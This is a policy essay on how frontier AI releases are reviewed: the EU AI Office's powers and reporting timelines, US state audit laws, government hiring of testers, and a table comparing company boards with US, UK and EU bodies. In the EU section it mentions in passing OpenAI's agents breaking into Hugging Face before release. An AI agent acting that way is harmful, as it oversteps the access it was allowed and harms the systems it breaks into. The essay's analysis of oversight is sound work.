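The European Union has the strongest written powers. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, and the European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce this since 2 August 2026. The office can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint outside experts to do so, and ask for access to the source code. If a risk is serious, the Commission can require safeguards, restrict the model in Europe or have it withdrawn. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover.

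The AI Office also receives the document that comes closest to a safety case. Most large developers have signed the EU's code of practice, although Meta refused and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. A developer that follows that chapter sends the office a report on each major model. The report must explain why the remaining risks are acceptable and what conditions would make that reasoning fail. A reviewer can look for defeaters in this report, which is hard to do with a list of test scores.

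The weakness is that the review can finish after the model is released. The report is due when the developer puts the model on the market, or in some circumstances up to 15 working days later, and no rule makes the developer wait for a reply. If a careful review takes the office in Brussels six weeks, customers may have been using the model for that long before the review is finished.

A late order can still limit the damage if the company keeps the model on its own servers, because it can change the safeguards or switch the model off. If the company has published the model for anyone to copy, withdrawing it achieves very little. The office also has less power over what happens before a model reaches the market, which is when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

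In 2025 the AI Office had more than 125 staff, but they also handled research funding and support for European industry, and only one of the office's units specialised in AI safety. A scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts can warn the office about a dangerous model, if they have enough information to do so. Developers whose models were already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The office has had its powers for only a few months and has almost no record of using them.

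### States that rely on auditors

American states have sought safety checks that don't require building a technical agency. Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, requires the largest frontier developers to commission independent audits starting in 2028.

California passed two laws in 2026, SB 813 and AB 1405, which Crowell & Moring describe as a process for validating AI auditors. SB 813 began as a plan for the state to approve private bodies that would certify AI developers, with some protection from lawsuits for developers that passed. AB 1405 began as a bill to make AI auditors register with the state and stay independent of the companies they audit. California laws signed in the autumn normally take effect on the following 1 January unless they set another date, which would mean 2027, but a working list of approved auditors will probably take longer.

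Illinois creates demand for audits, and California tries to make sure that auditors are fit to carry them out. Gujarat's old system of pollution audits shows why auditors' fitness matters. If California's process examines only qualifications, it will exclude people who know too little but not those who, like many of Gujarat's auditors, say what their client wants to hear.

Congress may go further. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan have drafted a bill that would have the federal centre license audit organisations and require every large developer to have a licensed auditor. Developers would not have to follow the auditor's recommendations, according to Transformer. The bill had not been introduced by July. Another proposal, the FRONTIER Act, would write into law many of the voluntary promises in the White House accord, including outside evaluation.

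An auditor's report could be more useful than a government test if it covered the whole safety case. But the audits in Illinois will mostly check whether a developer followed its own safety framework, so a board that received a clean report would still not know whether the framework was good enough.

### Can governments hire the experts?

People who oppose government review often argue that the state cannot hire anyone good enough to do it. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress in July 2026 that it is hard to recruit people into government and even harder to find testing experts, who could easily earn more elsewhere. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that he wanted to bring in talented people for "tours of duty". American civil servants rarely earn more than about $200,000 a year, and AI companies pay experienced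 researchers several times that.

The 737 MAX case seems to support him. DW's *Boeing and FAA at fault over 737 MAX certification* reports that the international team thought the FAA lacked the staff and expertise to oversee MCAS. The FAA was a large, old agency in a field where engineers' pay is less extreme than in AI.

Britain competes with the same companies for staff, including some with large offices in London, and has still built a team that finds flaws in their best models. The American centre also hired excellent people but had trouble keeping them. In April 2026 Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at Anthropic, became its director, and the White House removed him after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months. Paul Christiano, its head of AI safety, then joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation and withdrew from testing models for the government.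 None of these losses shows that experts refuse to work for the state, and Burns had accepted the job before he was removed.

A rough estimate also suggests that the reviews would not require an enormous number of people. Suppose developers release 40 major models a year, each with safety cases for four kinds of risk, and each case takes 624 hours to review, as DeepMind's did.

- 40 models × 4 cases × 624 hours = 99,840 hours.
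- At 1,600 working hours a year, that is about 62 reviewers.
- At $500,000 each, including computing and other costs, they would cost about $31 million a year.

This total is three times what Congress gives the centre now, but less than a third of the $100 million that Obernolte thinks it will need. The bill before Congress would provide $20 million. Even if each reviewer actually cost $1 million, the total would be below Britain's current budget.

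The estimate could easily be too low, because it allows one round of comments and no time for testing models. A thorough review of the most dangerous models would take far longer. More money also doesn't help if pay rules prevent an agency from spending it on salaries. But not all 62 people would have to be leading AI researchers. Safety engineers did part of the DeepMind review, and aviation, rail and nuclear power employ many people who know how to find gaps in a safety argument. A government could hire them more easily and pair them with a smaller group who understand the models.

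Governments will probably never match the developers' staff, and they will struggle to recruit the most famous researchers. But they can assemble a team good enough to find serious flaws if they fund it and don't interfere with its work.

### How boards and government bodies compare

The table sets the boards of AI companies beside the three government bodies as they stood in late 2026.

| | Company boards | US centre | UK institute | EU AI Office |
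|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | A few AI researchers among the directors, and no known technical staff of their own | Small, highly regarded team | More than three times the US centre's staff | One specialist safety unit, plus outside experts |
| Time | Early warning is possible, but members have few hours | Up to 30 days under the June 2026 order | As long as the company allows | No guaranteed time before release |
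| Access | Can demand any company document | Models, by agreement | Models, by agreement | Can demand documents, models and code |
| Independence | Company or owner gains from a release | No stake in a release, but close to the White House | No stake in a release, but needs companies' goodwill | No stake in a release, and a legal right to information |
| Power to stop | OpenAI's board can reverse a release; others can overrule executives | None, though the Commerce Department has restricted models | None | Can restrict or withdraw a model once it is on the market |
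| Published reasons | None | None since June 2026 | Some test results | Too early to tell |
| Reviews a whole safety case? | Can ask for one | Mainly tests abilities | Mainly tests abilities and safeguards | Receives a report with the developer's reasoning |
| Record | No publicly known refusal | Little influence on the decisions of 2026 | Has found flaws that developers missed | Almost none |

A company board has better access than a government review body and can act earlier. Its members can ask for any document months before a release and require changes while they are still easy to make, but they rarely have the time or staff to do so. This is the easiest weakness in the table to fix, since any company that trains a frontier model can afford ten engineers for its board committee.

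The difference in independence would be harder to remove. Directors of a valuable company may resist pressure to approve a release, but they will always face it. A civil servant in London loses nothing if a model comes out three months late. She may care too little about delays, which is why many people in industry prefer company boards. But for a catastrophic risk, it is better to have at least one reviewer who does not share in the profits.

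The power to stop a model is of limited use on its own. The FAA could have grounded the MAX in November 2018 but did not, and the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models without relying on the people who had tested them. To stop a dangerous release for the right reason, someone must see the evidence, someone must find the flaw, and someone with power must act on it. If any of these steps is unlikely, so is the whole sequence.

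Suppose a company board sees the relevant evidence 90% of the time, finds a serious flaw in 20% of those cases, and acts on half the flaws it finds. It would stop 9% of unsafe releases (0.9 × 0.2 × 0.5). If a government institute sees the evidence 60% of the time and finds the flaw in 60% of those cases, but executives act on only a fifth of its warnings, it would stop about 7%. If the institute instead sent its findings straight to the board, and the board acted on half of them, the two would stop 18%, even if the directors found no flaws themselves. These figures are invented, but the gain doesn't depend on their exact values, because it comes from combining the institute's skill at finding flaws with the board's power to act on them.

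Without any new agency or licence, a developer could agree that whenever the British institute or the American centre tests a model, the board committee gets the full findings at the same time as the executives. The committee would have to answer in writing before the release, as the nuclear commission's staff answer their advisers, and publish the findings and its answer with the dangerous details removed. If the directors went ahead against the advice, readers could compare their reasons with what happened next.
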